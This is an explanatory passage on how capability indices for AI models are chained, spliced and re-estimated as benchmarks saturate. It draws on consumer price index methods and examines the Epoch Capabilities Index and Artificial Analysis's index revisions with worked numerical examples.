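| 4 | 1.0 | 10 |

A Laspeyres index weights each price by the quantity bought at the start of the comparison. Chaining it from period to period gives:

- from period 1 to period 2, (0.5 × 10 + 100) / (1 × 10 + 100) = 0.955
- from period 2 to period 3, (1 × 5,000 + 100) / (0.5 × 5,000 + 100) = 1.962
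- from period 3 to period 4, no change, since the prices are the same.

The links multiply to 1.87, so the chained index shows inflation of 87 percent even though every price is back where it began. This happens because the index weights the price cut by sales of only 10 units and the return to the normal price by sales of 5,000. The Fisher index, which averages the results from old and new quantities, drifts much less but still ends at 0.979. Its drift comes from the third period, when shoppers are using up their stocks and the product hardly sells.

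The same thing can happen to an index of benchmarks. In the example, the old basket is at 64, the new basket is at 40 and the link factor is 1.6. In the next quarter, a grading fault lifts the new basket to 44, and the builder publishes 70.4. The builder then loses confidence in the new benchmark and returns to the old basket, where the best model still scores 64. Linking at the published level requires a factor of 70.4 / 64, or 1.1. Every score is the same as at the start, but the index is permanently 10 percent higher. An additive link would leave it 4 points too high. To avoid this, the builder has to correct the faulty value before calculating the next link.

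Diewert explains that chaining works well when prices and quantities follow smooth trends and badly when they fluctuate. The direction of the drift depends on how people respond to the fluctuations. According to von Auer, stockpiling can push a chained index down, while shoppers who try to keep their consumption steady can push it up substantially. An index of AI records is somewhat protected from drift because a record doesn't fall unless someone withdraws it. The risk is greater for an index that averages current models or changes its weights every quarter, as some schemes for gradually phasing out benchmarks do. Linking only when a benchmark enters or leaves the index reduces the number of links over which drift can build up.

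### Multilateral indices and splicing

Diewert lists four remedies for drift in price indices. A statistical office can compare every period with one fixed base, use weights from a whole past year, drop weights at the lowest level, or use a multilateral index. A fixed base suits an AI index only until its benchmarks saturate. Annual weights add nothing because benchmarks have no seasonal quantities to average over a year, and simple averages do not drift if the basket stays the same. Of the four remedies, only the multilateral index offers something new.

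A multilateral index compares each pair of periods by way of all the other periods. The ONS, in an article on the methods it planned to introduce from 2023, compares these to stepping stones. If $P_{a,b}$ is an ordinary two-period index from period $a$ to period $b$, and the data cover $K$ periods, the version known as GEKS is

$$\text{GEKS}_{1,t} = \left( \prod_{k=1}^{K} P_{1,k} \times P_{k,t} \right)^{1/K} .$$

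With Fisher indices for each pair of periods, Diewert's four-period example gives 0.995 in the third period and exactly 1 in the fourth, so the drift disappears. The results are also consistent across periods. The price change from January to March equals the change from January to February times the change from February to March, as UNSW BusinessThink's *New challenges for Consumer Price Indices* explains.

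The difficulty is that each new month of data changes the results for all the earlier months. Offices avoid constant revisions by calculating the index over a rolling window, for example the latest 25 months, and joining each window to the one before. This join is called a splice, and it is another link factor. Two successive 25-month windows share 24 months, and the office has to decide which of them to use:

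- a window splice uses the first shared month
- a half splice uses the middle one
- a movement splice uses the last
- a mean splice takes the geometric average over all of them.

The choice of splice can change measured inflation. In an example from the ONS article, two five-month windows share four months. The index values for those months are 1.012, 1.014, 1.023 and 1.026 in the first window and 1, 1.021, 1.016 and 1.018 in the second. The second window's value for the next month is 1.023. A movement splice multiplies this by 1.026 / 1.018 to get 1.031, which means inflation of 3.1 percent since the first month. A window splice gives 3.5 percent, and a mean splice gives 2.8 percent.

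The ONS chose a 25-month window and a mean splice, which limits the effect of any unusual month. Diewert also considers averaging the links the safest strategy. However, *Controlling drift when extending index series of consumer price change over time*, a comparison of splicing methods on Dutch sales data, points out that multilateral indices lose their consistency once an office links successive windows, so some drift can still return.

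An index builder can adapt the mean splice by measuring both baskets at several dates and averaging the link factors. This reduces the effect of any one lucky run or faulty grader. GEKS itself is less promising. Diewert and Shimizu prefer it when few products enter or leave, but warn that it can be unsatisfactory when many do, because each comparison uses only the products present in both periods. Benchmarks are replaced so quickly that frontier models released five years apart may share only a few, with the newer model at the ceiling of each. Statistical models that estimate AI ability and benchmark difficulty together make fuller use of such incomplete data.

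### Where the price analogy fails

Barr compares linking the capability index with linking a CPI, and the arithmetic is the same. But a price index has properties that make multiplicative linking reasonable, and an average of benchmark scores lacks most of them.

Prices have a natural zero and no upper limit, so a doubling means the same thing at any price level and an index can keep doubling indefinitely. A solve rate above 50 percent cannot double, and on a four-option test, random guessing scores 25 percent on average rather than zero. Price statisticians also want an index to give the same result whether milk is measured in litres or pints. For benchmarks, the similarly arbitrary choice between counting successes and counting failures changes the linked value in the example from 73.6 to 67.6.

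The upper limit on scores also rules out some standard ways of filling in missing data. When the ONS can't calculate a low-level price index for a month, it assumes that the index moved in line with the rest of its category. If prices in the category rose by 2 percent, an index that stood at 110 becomes 112.2. A builder who lacks a new score on an old benchmark can't safely do this. If the other scores rose by an average of 10 percent, a score of 92 would become about 101, which is above the maximum of 100.

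Imitating a CPI more closely produces even stranger results. Statistical offices calculate each item's price change since the base period and average the changes, because in an average of raw prices a car would far outweigh a loaf of bread. Over the year in the worked example, the new benchmark rose by 50 percent (from 20 to 30), and the other two rose by 6.7 and 10 percent. The average rise is 22 percent, which takes the index from 64 to 78.2. Most of that increase comes from the new benchmark, the hardest of the three, because its starting score was so low. A benchmark that went from 1 to 3 percent would triple, so a few lucky answers could dominate the index.

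Weights are a second weakness. In a CPI they come from household spending, so electricity counts for more than baked beans. The ONS can check these weights against national accounts and household surveys. Economists can also use the quantities people buy to work out how they respond to price changes. Diewert and Shimizu describe four approaches to constructing a price index, based on fixed baskets, statistical estimation, desirable mathematical properties and consumer behaviour. The first leads to the Fisher index and the second to a close relative, the Törnqvist index. According to the IMF chapter, these indices give essentially the same results in practice.

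An AI index has no spending data to set its weights, because nobody buys quantities of mathematics or coding benchmarks. This matters when a benchmark is retired without a direct replacement. When a category has too little data, the ONS either spreads its weight over the remaining categories in proportion or gives it all to the most similar one. If three categories have weights of 20, 20 and 60 and the first is dropped, the weights become 0, 25 and 75 under the first method, or 0, 20 and 80 under the second if the third category is the most similar. An index builder can use either method, but must judge which benchmarks are similar and how much each matters. Shares of spending on different kinds of AI work would be a better basis for the weights, at least for an index meant to guide business decisions.

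The link factor also depends on which models are in the overlap. The two models in the example had factors of 1.6 and 2.0, and pooling them gives (64 + 56) / (40 + 28), or 1.76. A statistical office collecting prices also has to choose which shops to sample, but it can draw a representative sample from thousands. A frontier index may have only three or four relevant models, and their developers may have trained them in different ways for the old or the new benchmark. The uncertainty in each link carries into all later values, so the choice of models matters more with each rotation.

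Some of the IMF chapter's advice applies well to AI indices. A office that measures prices only in the capital and wants to add the countryside can link the capital's old series to its new one. But if spending patterns in the areas are very different, the chapter advises against linking the old city index to the new national one, because the link assumes that prices in the added areas moved the same way in the past. The office should start a new national series and continue the comparable city series. By the same reasoning, a builder who adds image tasks to a text-only index should continue the text series separately. Multiplying the broader index by a link factor would imply that earlier models had improved at images as fast as they had at text.

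The chapter also warns that readers may not notice a revision if the office keeps the old reference year, and advises telling them that the linked series are not strictly comparable. A chart of an AI index could mark each changeover and list the link factor beside it so that readers can undo the link.

### Rerunning old models

An AI index builder can often run an old model on a new benchmark to see how it would have scored. This is an advantage over price statisticians, who can't go back and collect prices they didn't record. In one of the IMF chapter's examples, an office adds brisket and corned beef to its basket but has no earlier prices for either. It assumes that brisket followed the price of stewing beef and that corned beef followed the average for all meat.

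Suppose the second model in the worked example, which scored 56 on the old basket and 28 on the new one, was the leader a year before the changeover. The builder can then compare the chained series with one that uses the new basket throughout.

| | Year before changeover | Changeover | Year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chained index, multiplicative link | 56 | 64 | 73.6 |
| New basket throughout | 28 | 40 | 46 |

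The chained index rises by 8 points and then by 9.6, so progress seems to speed up slightly, but on the new basket the gain falls from 12 points to 6. The old basket understated the first year's progress because one of its benchmarks was close to its ceiling, and linking kept that understated gain in the chained index. The builder could detect this only by rerunning the older model on the new basket.

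Rerunning also lets the builder move the link to a date before the old benchmark saturated. If the additive link uses the older model, the offset is 56 − 28, or 28 points, and the series becomes 56, 68, 74. It shows the same gains as the new basket after the link and keeps the old basket's level for earlier years. A statistical office could do this only if it had already been pricing the new goods at the earlier date.

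This method works only while the old models are available. Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model, whose developer has published its parameters, can run it indefinitely, but a closed model is available only as long as its developer offers it. A builder should therefore run promising new benchmarks on the current leading models as soon as possible, even if a rotation is years away. The test conditions also have to match. An old model given today's prompts and tools may score higher than anyone could have achieved with it at the time, so the rerun measures what the model could have done, while the original score measures what its users could get from it. An index can reasonably track either, but a single series shouldn't switch between them.

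Newer models also have more opportunity to train on a benchmark after its release, while a model that predates the benchmark can't have trained on it. If leaked answers add 5 points to the newer model's average, only 7 of the 12 points it gains in the recomputed series before the changeover are real. Where the new benchmarks are too hard to separate the older models, the builder has to keep the old basket for those years and link the two baskets at a date when both gave informative scores.

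Recomputing means revising published values. Most countries' statistical offices avoid revising the CPI because governments and businesses use it to adjust payments. The builder of an AI index that feeds into company valuations has a similar reason not to revise past values. The builder can publish a chained series that is never revised alongside one that is recomputed at each rotation. Where the two show different rates of progress, the recomputed series is the better guide for any period in which the new basket separates the models and leaked answers are unlikely, because it compares the models on the same tests.

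## Can benchmarks be joined by estimating ability and difficulty instead?

If every model had taken every benchmark, an index builder could compare them all on the same tests without a link factor, but most of those scores don't exist. Exam boards have the same problem when two groups of candidates sit different papers. If one group averages 70 percent and the other 55, the first group may be more able, or its paper may have been easier.

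To find out, the board needs a link between the papers. It can put some of the same questions in both. If the two groups do equally well on the shared questions, the 15-point gap probably comes from the papers rather than the candidates. The SAT, the American college admissions test, repeats some questions so that scores from different years stay comparable. The board can also have some candidates sit both papers and compare their results.

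Linking tests through shared candidates is difficult when the candidates are people, because they get tired and learn from the first test. An AI model with fixed parameters doesn't learn from taking a test, so it can take any number of benchmarks. Linking through shared questions is riskier for AI because of contamination, and benchmarks from different teams rarely share questions. AI indices therefore rely mostly on shared models.

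Item response theory uses these overlaps to estimate ability and difficulty on a common scale. In its simplest form, the log-odds of a model's solve rate equal the model's ability minus the benchmark's difficulty. Suppose model X solves 73 percent of benchmark 1 and 27 percent of benchmark 2. Its log-odds are +1 and −1, so benchmark 2 is 2 units harder. Model Y has been tested only on benchmark 2 and solves 50 percent of it. Its ability is therefore 1 unit above X's, and it should solve about 88 percent of benchmark 1.

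Adding a hard new benchmark doesn't lower an index of this type. If leading models score 20 percent on it, the calculation assigns the benchmark a high difficulty and leaves the models' estimated abilities roughly unchanged.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies this idea to whole benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, with funding from Google DeepMind. The expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

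$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the model's ability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ is its slope. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. The slope determines how fast the score changes with ability around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares ARC-AGI with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the index scale.

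| Model's index value | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

ARC-AGI separates models near its difficulty more sharply than WeirdML does, but it saturates sooner. Since September 2024, the best models have gained about 14 index points a year, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, the top score would rise from 50 to 90 percent in about nine months on ARC-AGI and about two years on WeirdML.

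Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. About 81 percent of the 6,802 possible scores were missing, and the average model had scores on between seven and eight benchmarks. Epoch ran five of the benchmarks itself with a consistent set-up and took the other scores from outside sources, where prompts and tools often differed between models. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index has since grown to 41 benchmarks. Its data for 1 September 2026 cover about 230 models.

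The original method was least squares, which finds the abilities, difficulties and slopes that bring the predicted scores closest to the real ones. Epoch now uses a Bayesian method, which produces thousands of sets of plausible values. It publishes each model's average ability across these sets, with a 90 percent interval. The calculation doesn't use release dates, developers or training compute, so the index doesn't rise over time just because Epoch assumed it would.

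Claude Fable 5, the highest-ranked model in the September data, has a value of 162.5, with an interval from 159.3 to 165.8. That interval spans more than five months of progress at the recent rate. Claude Opus 5 is at 161.6, with an interval from 158.9 to 164.7. The intervals overlap almost completely, but the overlap doesn't show how likely Fable 5 is to be the better model, because both values depend on the same estimates of benchmark difficulty and so share some of their error. A proper comparison would count how often Fable 5 has the higher value across the plausible sets.

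### How well the formula fits

The original fit had 253 adjustable values, or one for about every five scores, so it could have matched the data well even if the formula was wrong. Ho and colleagues therefore used cross-validation, which tests the formula's predictions on scores left out of the fit. The formula explained 86 percent of the variation in those scores, with a typical error of about 10 percentage points.

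Much of that 86 percent comes from telling easy benchmarks from hard ones, which is less impressive than telling models apart on the same benchmark. Within individual benchmarks, the formula explained an average of 71 percent of the variation for those with more than 25 scores and 81 percent for those with more than 40.

The estimated rate of progress depended more on the choice of period than on the choice of benchmarks. One unit on the paper's scale equals roughly 24 points on the published index.

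| Data used | Frontier gain per year, in the paper's units | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis, from 2023 | 0.55 | 0.45 to 0.67 |
| 100 random subsets of the benchmarks | 0.54 (median) | 0.43 to 0.64 |
| Earlier models included | 0.42 | 0.37 to 0.46 |

The lower figure in the last row may reflect slower progress before 2023. But it rests on only about 100 extra scores, and Ho and colleagues consider the early estimates less reliable.

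They also fitted the formula separately to the benchmarks that leading developers report and to the rest. Estimated abilities were 0.12 units higher on the reported ones, about a fifth of a year's progress, but random splits of the benchmarks often produced gaps of that size.

A comparison with METR's time horizon, which was not an input to the fit, is more persuasive. Estimated ability explained 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62 percent for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data. An index that combined unrelated scores would be unlikely to do this well, although part of the correlation may come from both measures rising over time.

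### Why the scale needs two anchors

Benchmark scores determine the differences between abilities and difficulties, but not the scale's zero point or the size of its units. Suppose a model has ability 2 and a benchmark has difficulty 1 and slope 3. The expected score depends on 3 × (2 − 1) = 3. Adding 10 to both the ability and the difficulty leaves this value unchanged, since 3 × (12 − 11) = 3. Multiplying both by 20 and dividing the slope by 20 also leaves it unchanged, since 0.15 × (40 − 20) = 3.

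A builder has to fix two points to remove this freedom, much as the Celsius scale originally used the freezing and boiling points of water. Ho and colleagues fixed the difficulty and slope of one benchmark, WinoGrande, at 0 and 1. The published index fixes two models instead, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If their raw abilities are $C_S$ and $C_G$, any other model's index value is

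$$\text{ECI}_m = 130 + 20 \times \frac{C_m - C_S}{C_G - C_S}$$

The two anchors have no uncertainty interval, but only because Epoch measures everything else relative to them. Any error in their raw abilities shifts or stretches the values of the other models.

This is why a model's published value can change even if nobody retests it. Suppose the raw abilities are 1.0 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2.0 for GPT-5 and 3.0 for a third model. The third model's index value is 130 + 20 × 2.0 / 1.0, or 170. Epoch then adds new benchmarks on which GPT-5 does well, and GPT-5's raw ability rises to 2.2. The third model's raw ability stays at 3.0, but its index value falls to 130 + 20 × 2.0 / 1.2, or 163.3. That drop of 6.7 points equals almost six months of progress at 14 points a year.

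Every distance on the scale shrinks by one sixth. A model at 140 falls to 138.3, while one at 110 rises to 113.3. If all the models except the anchor keep their raw abilities, a slowdown or speed-up in the series will look the same in relative terms, but the rates of change in points per year will be lower.

Actual revisions have been smaller so far. Ho and colleagues list raw abilities for 17 well-known models. Once converted to the index scale with the two anchors, these abilities can be compared with the values from September 2026.

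| Model | 2025 paper, converted | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.0 | 126.2 |
| o1-mini | 138.3 | 136.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 140.7 | 143.0 |
| o1 | 141.2 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 146.7 | 147.1 |

Between Epoch AI's earlier fit and the September one, none of the 15 models that aren't anchors moved by more than about 2.3 points, or two months of progress, even though Epoch had changed both the statistical method and the data. GPT-5 nano rose by 2.3 points.

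However, this test is favourable because most of these models lie between the anchors or just below them. An error in the distance between the anchors affects models further away more. If that distance grew by 10 percent, o1 would fall by about 1.2 points and Claude Fable 5 by about 3. The effect will increase as the frontier moves further above GPT-5. Epoch AI's *FAQ* leaves open the option of new calibration points. That would keep the anchors close to the models readers care about, but it would change all the published values at once.

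### Re-estimating or freezing the past

A builder can avoid revisions by freezing every value once it is published. The self-published 2026 analysis behind the six-month retirement rule did this when it replayed four versions of the Artificial Analysis index, using Internet Archive copies of old leaderboards. It set OpenAI's o1 at 1,200, estimated each new benchmark's difficulty from models whose values were already fixed, and then used those benchmarks to place new models.

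In the resulting continuous series, GPT-5 scores 1,571 and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 1,900. In the original index, the top score fell from 69 in August 2025 to 61 about a year later because Artificial Analysis had switched to harder benchmarks. One version change altered the original scores by about 30 percent on average but left the frozen values unchanged.

The method keeps the frozen values fixed, so their lack of change is no evidence that they are right. A more useful check measured old models again using only the new benchmarks, and their values stayed within 1 percent. On a value of 1,571, that is about 16 points, or two to three weeks of progress at the growth rates in the analysis. This is a good result if it holds up, but percentages depend on where a scale starts, and the code is not yet public.

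Freezing can also hide a conflict between old values and new evidence. In the example above, the builder has published 130, 150 and 170 for three models with raw abilities of 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0. New benchmarks show that the second model's raw ability is really 2.2, but its published value stays at 150. A fourth model then arrives with a raw ability of 3.4. Its index value depends on which two old models the builder uses to place it:

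| Old models used | Value of the new model |
|---|---|
| First and second | 170 |
| First and third | 178 |
| Second and third | 180 |

Re-estimating everything together would put the third model at 163.3 and the fourth at 170. With frozen values, the fourth model may appear level with the third or 10 points ahead, and readers couldn't tell from the published series that the old values no longer fit. Any error would also affect the difficulty estimates for later benchmarks, because the builder uses the fourth model to make them.

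Frozen values, like an unrevised chained series, suit company valuations. Re-estimation is better for studying the rate of progress, if the publisher archives each version so readers can see how much past values have changed.

### What one index point means

Epoch describes the index as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Critics reply that the size of these steps comes from the formula. Suppose three models score 50, 75 and 95 percent on one benchmark. The step in estimated ability from the second model to the third is 1.7 times as large as the step from the first to the second with the S-shaped curve, but 0.8 times as large with a straight line.

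The data don't clearly favour either shape. When Ho and colleagues replaced the S-curve with a straight line that stops at 0 and 100 percent, the line explained 86.8 percent of the variation, compared with 86.4 percent for the S-curve. The choice matters less in the full index than in this example, because most models have some scores in the middle range, where the two shapes are nearly the same. It matters most for models at either end of the range, including the latest ones.

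The formula also assumes that every benchmark's curve has the same basic shape and differs only in position and slope. Without this assumption, a builder could still rank the models but couldn't tell how far apart they were. If models seem to improve steadily, their abilities may be rising steadily, or they may be rising unevenly while the curves of the newer benchmarks happen to offset the unevenness.

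The effect of an index point on scores also varies by benchmark. A gain of 5 points raises the log-odds of success by 0.4 on WeirdML and by 1.05 on ARC-AGI. If all benchmarks had the same slope, a point would change the log-odds equally on every test. That unit would be clearer, but builders would have to discard many useful benchmarks to get it, and it would still describe success on benchmark questions, which may not be proportional to success at work.

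Epoch says that a single ECI value means nothing by itself and that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI. When the index was launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the METR time horizon. At that rate, a steady rise of 14 points a year corresponds to a time horizon that grows about sevenfold each year. The same progress can therefore look steady or rapidly accelerating, depending on the measure. The index gives good evidence about which models are ahead and reasonable evidence about large changes of pace, but it can't establish that AI ability itself grows linearly.

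### Saturated benchmarks and weak connections

Epoch AI's capabilities index has no maximum value, and saturated benchmarks can stay in the fit, where they still help to place older models. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* calls the index "saturation-proof", but a new model can't get a precise value from tests it has nearly mastered. *A benchmark is a sensor* uses a simplified version of the index, in which a score of 50 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath implies an index value of 161.6, give or take 0.75, while a score of 95 percent implies 176, give or take 4.

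The second error is so much larger because the simplified version assumes that scores are equally noisy at every level. Epoch's Bayesian version assumes less noise near the limits. If $\mu$ is the expected score and $\sigma_b$ is the benchmark's noise at 50 percent, the standard deviation is

$$2\sigma_b\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$$

With this formula, the error at 95 percent would be about 1.7 points instead of 4, so scores near the ceiling have more influence on the index than they would if the noise were constant. On the same benchmark, a score of 98 percent has about 8 percent of the weight of a score of 50 percent, compared with 0.6 percent under constant noise.

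That is reasonable if the benchmark is sound, since real scores do vary less near the ceiling, but it can distort ability estimates when the answer key contains mistakes. Suppose a benchmark has difficulty 120, slope 0.15 and mistakes in 5 percent of its answers. Under the formula, a model with an ability of 160 should score 99.8 percent. Because of the mistakes it scores 95 percent, which corresponds to an ability of about 140. If $\sigma_b$ is 0.1, this score is almost five standard deviations below the expected one, so it lowers the ability estimate sharply. The fit can partly compensate with a gentler slope or more noise for that benchmark, but this makes its other scores less informative. A better remedy is to add a ceiling below 100 percent to the formula, based on an audit of the answer key.

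Epoch also limits the problem by including a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10 and 90 percent. A model that scored above 90 percent on all but three of its benchmarks would therefore have no index value, even though the index is called "saturation-proof". Estimating ability and difficulty together makes it easier to join new benchmarks to old ones, but someone still has to supply the new ones before the old ones saturate.

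New benchmarks have the opposite weakness, because most of their early scores are near zero. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest tests for this reason. The estimate can also depend heavily on the benchmark's slope. Claude Opus 4.6, which has an index value of about 155, scored 0.5 percent on ARC-AGI-3 at launch. That score implies a difficulty of about 181 if the slope is 0.2, but about 208 if it is 0.1. GPT-6 Astra's later score of 62.7 percent would then imply an index value of either 184 or 213, a difference of two years' progress. Other benchmarks would narrow this range, which is a good reason to require four informative scores.

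A single shared model can't separate difficulty from slope, even when its score is in a useful range. For example, if a model with an ability of 1 solves 27 percent of a new benchmark, and a newer model that has taken only that benchmark solves 88 percent, these scores aren't enough to determine the benchmark's difficulty and slope separately.

| Slope | Difficulty implied by the shared model | Ability implied for the newer model |
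|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 7.0 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

A second shared model with an ability of 2 would help, because it should score 38, 50 or 73 percent depending on which row is right. But typical errors are about 10 points, so a builder would need several such models to tell the first two rows apart. A large dataset doesn't solve this if few models connect its parts. According to *Epoch AI*, an outside reference entry on the organisation, Anthropic's internal version of the index isn't directly comparable with the public one because few results connect Anthropic's private benchmarks to Epoch's.

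### One ability or several?

The index gives each model a single ability score, although models differ in what they do well. The most obvious exceptions in the original fit were in coding, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, and in recognising places from pictures, where several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern.

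Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for such patterns with principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of benchmarks that explain most of the variation in scores. The largest component explained about half the variation, and models with a high value on it did well on almost everything. Another component, only just distinguishable from noise, was high for models that were good at tasks requiring many steps of computer use and worse at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models with the highest values were all Claude models, so Epoch calls this component "Claudiness".

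The figure of one half is approximate because Epoch filled in missing scores with averages from similar models, which may make the models look more alike than they are. The one large component could come from a single underlying ability that improves performance on everything, or from developers working on many separate skills at once because customers want all of them. Claudiness is weak evidence for separate skills, since Anthropic's emphasis on coding didn't bring an equal advantage in mathematics.

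If the skills are separate, changing the benchmarks can change the ranking even if the models stay the same. Suppose one model has an ability of 160 in coding and 150 in mathematics, and another has the reverse. With equal numbers of coding and mathematics benchmarks, both have an overall ability of about 155. If the builder doubles the number of coding benchmarks, the first model moves to about 157 and the second to about 153. The fit has no explicit weights, but the choice of benchmarks has much the same effect as weighting. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence.

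Epoch's two anchors are especially exposed to this. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is among the five models with the most Claudiness, and GPT-5 has the least. New benchmarks for computer use would tend to favour Claude 3.5 Sonnet and reduce the estimated distance between the anchors. If that distance shrank by 10 percent, a model at 162.5 would rise to about 166 without any change in its raw ability. New tests of vision or mathematics would tend to have the opposite effect. Using two anchors with similar profiles, or averaging several models at each end, would make the scale more stable.

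A builder can also publish separate series for different skills. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and re-estimates a model's ability from its mathematics or software scores alone. A model with 160 in mathematics and 155 overall performs on mathematics tests like a typical model with 160 overall. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that Claude's software advantage has lasted through most generations. Its weakness in mathematics may be shrinking, since the mathematics scores of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within 1 point of their overall scores.

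Epoch's mathematics and software series can't show whether AI is improving faster in one domain than in the other. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150 in both series, so each rises by 20 points between those models even if the real gain was twice as large in one domain.

An extension from August 2026 estimates four abilities for each model: solving abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, carrying out long tasks, and answering the kinds of questions in older tests. It also includes human test-takers. A single scale works badly for them because most people do very well on ARC-AGI but score close to chance on GPQA, while many models do the reverse.

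The four-ability version predicted left-out scores much better than a one-ability version. But only 6 percent of its score table was filled, and at first repeated runs produced different sets of abilities. The researchers had to add assumptions, for example that experts are at least as good as generalists at every skill and that each new release in a model family is probably better than the one before. Even with these assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently. No frontier model had taken the tests that best define the fourth ability, so these models' values for it come mostly from the assumptions.

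Ho and colleagues used a single ability to see whether the simplest version would work, and they suggest trying several abilities next. One number is a reasonable summary for comparing AI models as long as the benchmarks cover a stable mix of skills. Separate series are safer for comparing models with people or tracking a change in that mix, but builders will need many more shared scores to estimate them well.

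## What have index builders done when benchmarks filled up?

Artificial Analysis, which tests and ranks AI models, changed the set of benchmarks in its Intelligence Index five times between January and October 2026. That year it also made four smaller updates to graders and rating methods. Unlike Epoch AI's index, the Intelligence Index has no difficulty estimates to adjust for a harder test, so its published scores shift abruptly when the benchmarks change.

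### Five baskets in ten months

The table combines the company's version history with its announcements. VentureBeat and other outlets covered the January overhaul. Barr lists the two solve rates, which are GPT-5.2's from December 2025.

| Version | Tests removed | Tests added | Stated reason | Known top solve rate | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v4.0, January | MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025, LiveCodeBench | GDPval-AA, AA-Omniscience, CritPt | Saturation, closer to real use | AIME 2025: 100% | Top score fell from 73 to about 50 |
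| v4.1, 16 June | IFBench, Terminal-Bench Hard, τ²-Bench Telecom | Terminal-Bench 2.1, τ³-Banking | Saturation of IFBench, shift to agents | – | Falls of about 5 to 12 points |
| v4.1.1, 6 August | None | None (new graders) | More reliable grading | – | Mostly under 1 point, largest rise 2.7 |
| v4.2, 4 September | GPQA Diamond | AA-Briefcase, GDP.pdf | Saturation, realism, less gaming | GPQA Diamond: 93% | Falls of 10 to 16 points, together with v4.3 |
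| v4.3, 7 September | Terminal-Bench 2.1, τ³-Banking | Terminal-Bench 4.0, AutomationBench-AA | Harder and broader tasks, less saturation | – | See v4.2 |
| v5, 27 October | GDPval-AA, SciCode, AA-LCR, Humanity's Last Exam, CritPt | FrontierCode 2.0, Terminal-Bench-Science, HLE-Diamond, CritPt v2 | More private tests, real-world use | – | GPT-6 Astra up 4 points, GLM-5.3 down at least 10 |

In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, because it no longer distinguished frontier models well enough. This is the loss-of-separation criterion, which can justify removing a test whose leaders all score 80 percent. The announcement includes no IFBench scores, so readers can't tell whether the top models had reached 90 percent, the threshold in Barr's protocol. The announcements of v4.2 and v4.3 also leave out the top scores on the tests they retire,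 so outsiders can't see how the company decided those tests were saturated.

GPQA Diamond probably remained in the index too long. GPT-5.2 had solved 93 percent of it nine months before it was removed. Because the test had a weight of 6 percent in v4.1, a model with that score could gain at most 0.4 more index points from it.

Other tests stayed in the basket only briefly. AIME 2025 entered in August 2025 and left after five months. Terminal-Bench 2.1, in which an agent completes tasks by typing commands, and τ³-Banking, a customer-service test, both lasted from 16 June to 7 September. Those 83 days are shorter than the 90-day overlap window in Barr's protocol. An annual review in January would have missed both tests.

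The company also retires individual questions. The second version of CritPt, a test of research-level physics, has 70 problems, but Artificial Analysis counts only 40 towards the index because seven frontier models had solved the other 30 in all five attempts. This is the closest thing in the index to a written saturation trigger, though it applies to individual problems rather than whole benchmarks.

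GPT-6 Astra leads on the 40 hard problems with 72 percent. If it also solves the 30 easy ones, it would score about 84 percent on the full set, so dropping them raised the headroom from 16 points to 28. Dropping them did not make the test more precise, because a lead of 10 points on the hard set is the same four problems as a lead of 6 points on the full set.

### One model, three scores

When Claude Fable 5 came out, a week before v4.1, Artificial Analysis scored it nearly 5 points above GPT-5.5, the best model from any other lab. MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026), a third-party copy of the leaderboard from 7 June, lists GPT-5.5 at 60.2, which puts Fable 5 at about 65. Fable 5's score was 60 on 16 June and 50 on 7 September, under v4.3.

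Comparing the copy with the company's later figures shows how unevenly a new basket affects different models.

| Model | v4.0, early June | v4.1, 16 June | Link factor, v4.0 to v4.1 | v4.3, 7 September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | about 65 | 60 | 1.08 | 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.4 | 56 | 1.10 | |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.2 | 55 | 1.09 | |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 57.2 | 46 | 1.24 | |
| MiniMax M3 | 54.7 | 44 | 1.24 | |
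| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 53.8 | 42 | 1.28 | 26 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.5 | 44 | 1.17 | |

The three leaders have almost the same factor, while the weaker models lost about twice as many points as the leaders. DeepSeek V4 Pro went from 3 points behind MiniMax M3 to level with it. MiMo-V2.5-Pro lost more than half its score in three months, and its gap to Fable 5 grew from 11 points to 24. Saturated tests had probably hidden part of that gap. Version 4.1 also widened it by giving more weight to agent tasks, and the published totals don't separate the two effects.

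Replacing one benchmark with another can change a model's index score by several points. Suppose a model scores 93 percent on GPQA Diamond and 33 percent on GDP.pdf, a test of answering questions about long professional documents. Moving 6 percent of the index's weight from GPQA Diamond to GDP.pdf lowers the model's index score by 3.6 points.

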